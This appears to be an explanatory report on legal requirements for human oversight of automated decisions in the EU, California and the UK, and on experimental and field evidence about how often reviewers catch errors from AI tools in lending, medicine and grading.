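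Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organization cannot avoid the rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee sign whatever the computer decides. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, closed another route. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. A bank refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had scored her. It described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

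On that view, the scoring company had no decision to explain, even though it knew how the score worked and the bank that made the decision did not. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court on the risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 in this way. On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse credit. The ruling rests on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

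Suppose a lender's officers refuse 990 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores. Under the SCHUFA ruling, that pattern may be enough for the score to count as the decision, even if the officers read each file carefully and found the score nearly always right. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) read the ruling this way in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They argue that a decision can be automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even when the person responsible has real power to decide, and even when the provider and deployer have met every oversight duty in the AI Act.

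In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) opposed it because the article would no longer be framed as a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member states dropped the revision, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and Parliament is expected to agree its own in February, according to the netzpolitik.org article *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Article 22 remains in force unchanged until the member states and Parliament agree on a text.

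California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more concretely. Its rules on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and businesses that use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. A human is involved only if that person:

- knows how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision
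- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

The definition is the clearest of the four, but it applies to fewer lenders than it seems to, because California's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that came into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets the government settle particular cases by regulation.

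The consequences of failing these tests differ as much as the wording:

| Law | Test | If the organisation fails it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Provider enables five abilities; deployer assigns competent, trained people with authority and support | Breach of duty, with possible fines |
| GDPR | Decision not based solely on automated processing; a score can be the decision | Decision unlawful unless an exception applies |
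| California | Reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and can change the decision | Business must give notice, information on request, and usually an opt-out or a human appeal |
| UK | Meaningful human involvement | Organisation must inform the person and allow representations, human intervention and a challenge; stricter limits for sensitive data |

A British lender can therefore lawfully automate most refusals if it offers the safeguards, so it has less reason than a German lender to pretend that a person made the decision.

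### Three loan officers

Three hypothetical officers review the refusals that a model recommends. None is a good safeguard, and some of their weaknesses are easier to detect under the laws than others.

Amira can reverse any refusal but has ten seconds to review each one. The EDPS says review time depends on the judgment involved: confirming that a photo shows someone driving is quicker than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. In ten seconds, Amira can see that a recorded income of zero contradicts the payslip beside it, but she can't read three months of bank statements. When a case depends on those statements, she fails California's test because she cannot analyse them. She also falls short of the European guidelines and probably of the British test. It is harder to argue that her review falls short under the AI Act. She has authority, so a regulator would have to show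 that ten seconds doesn't amount to "necessary support" or that nobody could oversee the system effectively at that pace.

Ben has an hour per case, but his screen shows only the score and the word "refuse". His review fails California's test because he cannot see the other relevant information, and the European guidelines suggest the same conclusion. The five clauses of Article 14 cover the system and its output, but surprisingly none mentions evidence about the person affected by the decision. Ben could understand the model perfectly and still not discover that it had used the wrong applicant's income. A regulator would again have to rely on the general words "effectively" and "support".

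Chloe has an hour, the whole file and written authority to override, but she loses her bonus if she overrides more than 2% of refusals. On paper she meets all three parts of California's definition, unless the regulator decides that her authority isn't real because using it could lose her the bonus. The SCHUFA approach has an advantage here because it depends on results. If the penalty deters her from overriding, nearly every low score ends in refusal, and the bank's records show this.

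Chloe's position is realistic. Managers in Poland's employment offices discouraged overrides. The EDPS describes a similar problem in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy and many processed notices without proper review.

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a more systematic way to find such weaknesses. They argue that oversight is effective only if the overseer meets four conditions:

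- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the person can know the relevant facts about the system and the situation.
- **Self-control:** the person can act on their own judgment, which exhaustion or distraction may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risks that the oversight is meant to address.

Amira lacks epistemic access because she has too little time, and Ben lacks it because he doesn't have the documents he needs. Chloe has epistemic access, but her employer pays her to pursue a different goal.

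The laws cover causal power best, through the override, the stop button and repeated requirements for authority. They cover knowledge fairly well, apart from the gap in Ben's case. The AI Act touches on self-control when it mentions automation bias. The laws barely address intentions. A legislature can't order an officer to care about applicants, but it could forbid employers to punish overrides made in good faith. None of these four laws expressly does so.

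### Enforcing a duty of awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They doubt that the duty to enable awareness of this bias will be easy to enforce, partly because the Act places it only on the provider. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but workload, training and working conditions also cause automation bias, and the deployer controls those. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention the bias. They argue that deployers should share the duty, since the "competence" and "support" that Article 26 requires make little sense without it.

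A provider may also try to comply with Article 14 by showing a pop-up warning that people tend to trust computers too much. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this is not enough because the article requires oversight to be effective, so a provider should have to check whether its measures work. If they are right, evidence that reviewers showed automation bias could help prove a breach. The maximum fine for most companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

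One bad decision rarely proves bias, because a careful reviewer can also make a mistake. Suppose officers miss 20% of a certain kind of error when they work alone and 40% when they see the model's wrong answer first. An investigator would need about 80 such cases under each condition to detect even that large a difference reliably. If the model is wrong 4% of the time, collecting 80 errors takes about 2,000 decisions. Such data will seldom be available in a lawsuit about one refused loan or one missed clot.

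Sometimes people also cannot agree on what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the provider of a hiring system promises that it will select candidates from each group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The ratio is 75%, which breaches the promise, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law rather than the provider's threshold. If the overseer accepts the list, it is hard to tell whether automation bias influenced the decision.

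Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the most practical evidence is expert testimony about the conditions of review, based on logs, instructions and the time stamps of decisions. This would work well against Amira's employer, since thousands of ten-second approvals are easy to find in a log. It would be less effective against Chloe's employer, because her log shows an hour of apparent attention to each file. They also want technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to cover biases besides excessive trust. Warning reviewers only about excessive trust could teach them to reject good outputs.

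The duty doesn't cover every system that could cause the bias. Some systems in sensitive fields are not classed as high-risk if the provider judges that they pose no significant risk, for example because they only check an assessment a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may still defer to such a system, and that no authority reviews the provider's judgment before the product goes on sale.

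### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks the trouble lies deeper than drafting. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input. His argument runs roughly as follows:

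1. Governments allow algorithms in high-stakes decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects people only if overseers can tell good outputs from bad ones and act accordingly.
3. Experiments and experience indicate that people cannot do this reliably. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and improve little when they receive explanations or training.
4. The condition therefore doesn't provide the protection it promises.
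5. It nevertheless makes flawed tools look safe, so agencies adopt tools they could not otherwise justify and shift the blame for errors to front-line staff.

Green concludes that such policies can do more harm than good. He would replace them with "institutional oversight." Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

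Evidence can settle only the third premise, which is easy to overstate. Unreliable reviewers can still be useful: the restrained team in the earlier example caught only 30% of errors but still reduced the total. Whether real reviewers do as well depends on the task, which is a stronger reason to demand evidence, as Green does, than to abandon review.

The fifth premise depends on what agencies would do without the policies. If they would drop the flawed tool, Green is right that oversight rules do harm. If they would use it with no review at all, the rules may still help a little. Article 14 offers some protection against the misuse he describes, since it treats oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider that relies on reviewers to compensate for an inaccurate model is violating the Act. It is unknown whether regulators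 will enforce it that way.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give reasons to keep human oversight that don't depend entirely on catching errors. A person can answer for a decision, which software cannot, and can respond to circumstances the rules didn't foresee. Their example is a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings at home and adjusts the deadlines. However, they accept that overseers often lack time and knowledge, and they find that the AI Act only partly supports the aims they set out. Among other gaps, it gives little detail on how a deployer should organise oversight or how long it should last.

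Green wrote about governments, and his remedy fits a bank or hospital less well, since a bank's customers don't vote on its credit model. But a regulator could demand the same evidence before launch, much as the FDA does for the accuracy of some medical devices. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* makes a similar but milder proposal that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer. The demand for evidence seems the most useful part of Green's case, because it would keep human review where it works and stop organisations from getting credit for it elsewhere.

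### Who answers for a failure

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator takes the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

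A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how this can happen. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS recounts that federal investigators blamed her inattention but also found that Uber had done too little to ensure its drivers kept watching the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which settled with the victim's family. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, so the case doesn't fit Elish's metaphor exactly. But she alone was held criminally responsible, even though Uber had designed a job that people do badly.

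Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. By that standard, if only the missing documents could have shown that a refusal was wrong, Ben's employer should take the blame, not Ben.

The AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers but, as Corrêa and colleagues note, does not directly regulate liability. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, so people harmed by AI in the EU mostly depend on national negligence law, product liability and data protection law. Agyei separates legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. One failure can involve all four, but a medical board can also discipline a doctor whom nobody sues, and a regulator can fine a hospital without compensating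 the patient.

Suppose clot detection software misses a clot, the radiologist misses it too, and the patient dies. A court would generally ask whether a reasonably careful radiologist would have found it. If the radiologist's job was to read the whole scan, the software's failure to flag the clot is a weak defence. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that US law mainly protects doctors who follow the usual standard of care. A doctor who follows unusual AI advice and harms a patient risks liability, while one who rejects unusual advice that would have helped is generally safe. This gives doctors a reason to use AI to confirm what they already think, which wastes much of its value. The incentive could reverse if using AI becomes the standard of care.

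The hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, and it can also be liable for its own, for example if it knew that the software was not receiving some scans and did nothing. The provider may be liable if the product was defective. For products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, a new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person then has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the provider was careless. The provider of a defective clot detector also can't reduce what it owes the victim because someone else's mistake, such as the radiologist's, contributed to the harm, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards.

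American law is less favourable to the patient on this point. Courts often hold that the maker of a drug or medical device meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is then responsible for using the information. If courts apply this rule to clinical AI, an AI provider could protect itself with a list of limitations that few doctors have time to read.

The new EU directive doesn't help a wrongly refused borrower, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost chance to borrow. The borrower can seek compensation under the GDPR, but must show an infringement and actual damage. If a reviewer like Chloe signed the refusal, the bank will argue that a human made the decision and that Article 22 never applied. Records of overrides, and of how bonuses depend on them, could prove otherwise, but they belong to the bank.

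## How often reviewers catch the AI's errors

Reviewers protect people from an AI's mistakes only when they notice them, whatever the law requires. Experiments can measure the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, because the researchers plant the errors and know where they are. In routine work nobody has a list of the AI's mistakes, so researchers rely mostly on cases where the reviewer and the AI disagreed.

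The mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites as evidence of automation bias produced some of the lowest catch rates. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for cancer. With each image the radiologists saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

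| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, but they still let more than half through. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The task was also demanding. Radiologists had several categories to choose from, so they could get a rating wrong without missing a cancer.

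### A heart-sound AI that gets worse

A system that works well and then fails may be harder to oversee than one that is wrong at a steady rate, because its good record gives people a reason to stop checking. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They call all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were doctors in specialist training, and 11 were experienced doctors.

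The participants listened through headphones to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had actually set its answers by hand. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

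Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the AI's errors there. That is a higher rate than in the mammogram results, but random guessing would have caught 50% on this yes-or-no task.

Half the participants also classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer. These unaided answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, so neither tiredness nor harder recordings can easily explain the decline. From the second block on, participants did better than the failing AI but worse than people working without it.

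Participants also rejected some of the AI's correct answers. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, but participants who had its advice were right 81% of the time. The error formula implies that they rejected 10% to 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one mistake.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. On five-point scales, participants' average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03, although the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. Their confidence in their own answers fell by about as much, and sooner. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

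One person also sees too few cases to detect a moderate decline in the AI's accuracy. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, and the doctor's errors are unrelated to the AI's. The two will agree on about seven of ten cases when the AI is 90% accurate, and on five or six when it is 60% accurate. A doctor could not tell that drop from chance. A safety officer who pooled 480 cases from 48 such doctors would expect agreements to fall from 336 to 264, a drop far too large to be chance. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to detect malfunctions. Failing to notice the errors in the last block is harder to excuse, because there the same doctor would agree with the AI on only two or three cases in ten.

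### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think about a case before they can rely on the AI. In the form Schlicker and colleagues tested, the reviewer must commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's output. The idea is that a person who sees the AI's answer first will anchor on it and look for evidence that it is right, while someone who has already examined the case should treat the AI's answer as one more piece of evidence.

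Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned 24 participants to judge before seeing the AI's answer and 24 to see the answer first. In the last block, those who judged first ended with 52% of their answers right, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had expected the group that judged first to override more of the AI's errors.

The 12.5-point gap is weak evidence that forcing made things worse in that block, because the groups were small and individual scores varied widely. A simple calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% range from about 2 points in favour of forcing to 27 points against it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that forcing gave no large benefit there.

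Forcing participants to answer first did produce independent answers, and on average those answers were better than the ones they gave after revising. When the AI is the second reader, a hospital may therefore gain little from having the radiologist answer first if it lets them change that finding without a record. Keeping both answers and sending disagreements to another person preserves the radiologist's original judgment.

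The experiment has several limits:

- Participants heard isolated recordings in a quiet room, with no patient to examine and no other test results.
- Nearly half reported no professional experience, although statistical adjustment for experience didn't change the conclusions.
- The blocks always came in the same order, and the decline was much faster than most real drift.
- The last block combined total failure with mismatched sounds and pictures, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

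Always being wrong is also an unusual fault for a yes-or-no system, because anyone who noticed could get every case right by reversing its answers. The middle blocks, where the AI was right about half the time, better represent an ordinary malfunction, and participants would have done better without the AI in those blocks too.

### Would any wrong advice do the same?

Language models can explain their verdicts, and *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident text could make automation bias more likely. Training might counteract this. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could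 consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

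If the planted errors did their damage only in the three cases that contained them, they cost about 28 points in each. The loss was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The 20-hour course clearly did not make these physicians immune. It may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. (The team has since tested a behavioural nudge, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

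Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong advice from any source would lower doctors' scores. Qazi and colleagues compared good advice with bad advice, both from an AI. The same wrong diagnoses from a trusted colleague might have lowered the doctors' scores just as much, in which case "automation bias" is the wrong name for what Qazi and colleagues measured. Warning doctors about AI will do little good if they defer to any confident suggestion.

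To separate the two explanations, researchers have to show people the same error and change only its supposed source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested score of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four were correct, so the fair score was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair score was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient.

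When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' own grades missed the fair score by an average of 1.38 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. Adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics raises it to 0.30 points, or 22%, which is the paper's headline figure.

When the suggestion was too lenient, its supposed source made no statistically significant difference. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the AI label left teachers 0.4 points further from the fair score, which would be a larger effect than the one for harsh errors.

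The results largely support Zwaan and colleagues. Teachers who saw a colleague's wrong score were still off by 1.4 points, even though they could have read the correct answer off the checklist. Some of that error may reflect ordinary differences in grading, since no teachers graded without a suggestion. The AI label added much less error than was already there, but the direction of the added error is worrying for organisations that rely on people to correct AI scores that are too harsh on applicants or students.

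The teachers' scepticism about AI didn't protect students from its harsh grading mistakes. Teachers rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a human colleague, and most did not want to use it. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou said in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026). The AI label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but little effect among the rest. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the estimates overlap.

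The evidence is weak for the proposed explanation that teachers see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. Teachers rated the human grader as more capable than the AI in both scenarios. They also rated ability only after choosing a grade, so their ratings may partly be a way of justifying that choice.

Doctors can also hold on to an AI's mistake when the evidence against it builds up case by case. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by Viñas and colleagues in which an AI wrongly labelled some patients with a fictitious disease as highly sensitive to a treatment and others as less sensitive. In the first, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors judged it more effective in the "highly sensitive" patients. They made the same mistake in the second, in which the treatment did nothing. The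 AI recommended more doses for the "highly sensitive" patients, so doctors who followed it would also have seen more of those patients recover after a dose. This could make the treatment seem more effective even to doctors with no special trust in AI. A comparison with labels from a human expert would help to show whether trust in AI played a part.

### Drafted replies to patients

Primary care physicians in the United States get almost 50 electronic messages from patients a day, according to MedStar Health's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, and more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help answer them. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 of these physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients, as they would before sending them. Four drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*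 lists them:

- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Twenty doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patient messages, including four drafts with errors. For each flawed draft, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to fix the error, and 35% to 45% sent the draft unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*.

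The gap between the two sets of figures shows that in roughly a quarter of cases, a doctor edited the flawed draft but left the dangerous part unchanged. A hospital that counts edits as proof of review would have recorded these messages as checked.

Twenty doctors and four errors are too few to measure the catch rate precisely, and doctors may take more care when the patient is real. But more than a fifth of the drafts were seriously flawed, which should have made the doctors more suspicious than a better system would. Even if only one draft in 50 were seriously wrong, a doctor who answered 50 messages a day and still caught only a third of the errors would send a seriously wrong reply about two days in three.

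Reviewers can do much better with other kinds of text. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A likely reason is that clinicians who check a transcript know what they meant to say, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. The draft reply about the stomach bug did make sense, so to see the problem, the doctor had to go back to the parent's message and think of another diagnosis.

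Invented events may also be fairly easy to catch when the reviewer was there. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes, which found one that described a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the passage, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. The audit also found six omissions, but physicians writing those notes by hand left out the same items 58% of the time, which suggests that many of them were unimportant.

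*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI's drafted replies and edited nearly all of those they used. This suggests more scrutiny than Biro and colleagues found, although their experiment shows that an edited message can still be wrong. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a newer analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, which found that AI drafts still introduce errors for doctors to correct.

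Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they checked about 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more. The survey doesn't show whether those who checked less were complacent or knew from experience which passages needed checking. Biro and colleagues' results suggest complacency is the likelier explanation, since the doctors in their study missed errors that could have killed a patient.

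### What 32,501 scans can and cannot show

Studies of routine practice avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but the researchers don't know in advance which AI results are wrong. Northwell, a New York network of 19 hospitals, used Aidoc's clot detector on 32,501 chest CT scans for suspected lung clots between September 2021 and February 2023. Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports that the radiologists, who could see the AI's result when they made their own diagnosis, agreed with it on 97.8% of scans. A program that never flagged anything would have matched the radiologists' diagnosis on about 90% of scans, because only about one in ten showed a clot.

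Expert radiologists then reviewed the 708 disagreements. They sided with the original radiologist in 77% of them, according to results presented in December 2024, and in 88.7% according to a later analysis of the same scans. The percentages in the earlier results allow an approximate breakdown:

| Disagreement | Scans | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reported a clot, AI did not | 462 | 392 | 70 |
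| AI flagged a clot, radiologist did not | 246 | 153 | 93 |
| **Total** | **708** | **545** | **163** |

Radiologists therefore caught at least 392 clots that the AI had missed. The study can't show what share of the AI's misses they caught, because experts reviewed only the scans on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed. If both missed a faint clot, the scan counted as an agreement and the experts never looked at it. Automation bias would make these shared misses more common and would also raise the agreement rate.

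Even a small rate of shared errors would greatly lower the estimated share of the AI's missed clots that radiologists caught. The radiologist and the AI both called about 29,000 scans clear. If one in 200 of those contained a clot, radiologists caught 73% of the clots the AI missed, but if one in 75 did, they caught only half. A random check of these scans, like the London trust's check of unflagged ones, would show which estimate is more accurate.

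The disagreements are still enough to tell whether review reduced the total number of errors, because errors shared by the radiologist and the AI would occur with or without review. By the earlier figures, radiologists corrected 545 of the AI's errors and wrongly rejected 163 of its correct answers, for a net gain of 382. The later figure makes the gain larger. So radiologists at Northwell clearly made fewer errors with the software than the software would have made alone, but these data provide little evidence on whether the software helped the radiologists.

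*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for deference by comparing doctors' notes written with and without a chatbot's assessment. A classifier trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, which the paper treats as compelling evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's conclusions. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying but is weaker evidence about whether doctors catch errors, because a doctor who accepts one bad assessment among many good ones would barely alter the overall pattern.

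### Learning or complacency

Radiologists reject fewer of the problems an AI tool flags as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for suspected lung clots at a large academic health system, before and after it introduced an AI detector between 2019 and 2022. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, radiologists diagnosed one in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

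The fall could mean that radiologists learned how good the software was, or that they stopped checking it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for learning. In its experiment, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. If the radiologists in the health system began with the same excessive doubt, accepting more flags was an improvement. The steady 2% to 3% rate of contradicting the AI's negative results also fits, since that rate would probably have fallen too if radiologists had generally stopped thinking for themselves.

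Death rates were roughly unchanged after the AI was introduced, but this is weak evidence that accepting more of its flags did no harm. The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so the fall in rejected flags from 30% to 12% affected only about 2% of all scans. The likely harm from accepting a false flag is unnecessary treatment with blood thinners, which can cause bleeding but rarely causes death. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to examine complications in later work.

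Northwell's results suggest some complacency. Its experts found a real clot in about 38% of the flags that radiologists had rejected. If the same share applied here, about 11 of the 30 rejections per 100 flags in the first year were mistakes and 19 were correct. Radiologists who learned perfectly would have stopped making the 11 mistakes and still rejected 19 flags. They rejected 12, so they would now be accepting about seven false flags in every 100. But the 38% figure may not apply here, because radiologists who reject 30% of flags may well be rejecting a higher proportion of real clots than Northwell's did.

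Follow-up scans offer a little direct evidence. Judging from the published percentages, only about 26 patients had another AI-assisted scan within 30 days of a rejected flag. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that about eight of them had a clot and about 17 did not. The share with a clot, 31%, is not far from Northwell's. But a new clot could have formed between scans, and doctors are more likely to rescan patients they are worried about.

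Five years after the launch, the median radiologist rejected almost no flags, while the most sceptical rejected about half. Much of this spread could be chance, because the median radiologist read only about five of these scans a month and would have seen roughly seven flags a year. A manager could also learn little from rejection rates about how carefully each radiologist checked. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert. Those who did so least and those who did so most both rejected about 19% of flags, compared with 9% for a group in between. The first group may have ignored the software, while the second may have examined it closely.

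Experts could test whether radiologists had learned or become complacent by rereading scans from the first and third years on which radiologists accepted the AI's flag. The experts would not be told the year or the AI's answer. The share of false clots among the accepted flags would have risen if radiologists had stopped checking, and stayed level or fallen if they had learned.

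## Whether a human with AI does better than AI alone

The Northwell radiologists made fewer errors than their clot detector would have made alone, but nobody measured how many they would have made without it. Complementarity, also called synergy, means that a human and an AI together do better than either alone, so testing for it requires comparing the pair with each. Many studies test only for an improvement over the unaided human, which is much easier to achieve. In the earlier example, the doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. If the doctor reached 86% with the AI's help, that would be 6 points better than the doctor alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone.

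A hospital that must have a doctor make the diagnosis wants to know whether AI raises the doctor's 80%, but a hospital deciding whether to keep a doctor in the loop needs to know whether the doctor lowers the AI's 90%. Medical studies often don't show this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, about 86% of which reported a positive result. Only 36 of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI also reported how the AI did alone, so the other 31 could not show whether adding a clinician made the AI's results worse.

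### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected experiments that tested humans alone, AI alone, and the two together. They selected 74 papers from 5,126 search results. The papers were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported 106 experiments with 370 separate results. The participants included doctors, students and people doing paid tasks online.

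Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g to combine results from such different tasks. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

| Human and AI together, compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
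| The better of the two, where that was the human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. The difference between the last two rows matters more than the average. People who were better than the AI improved with its advice, but when the person was worse than the AI, the pair did worse than the AI alone.

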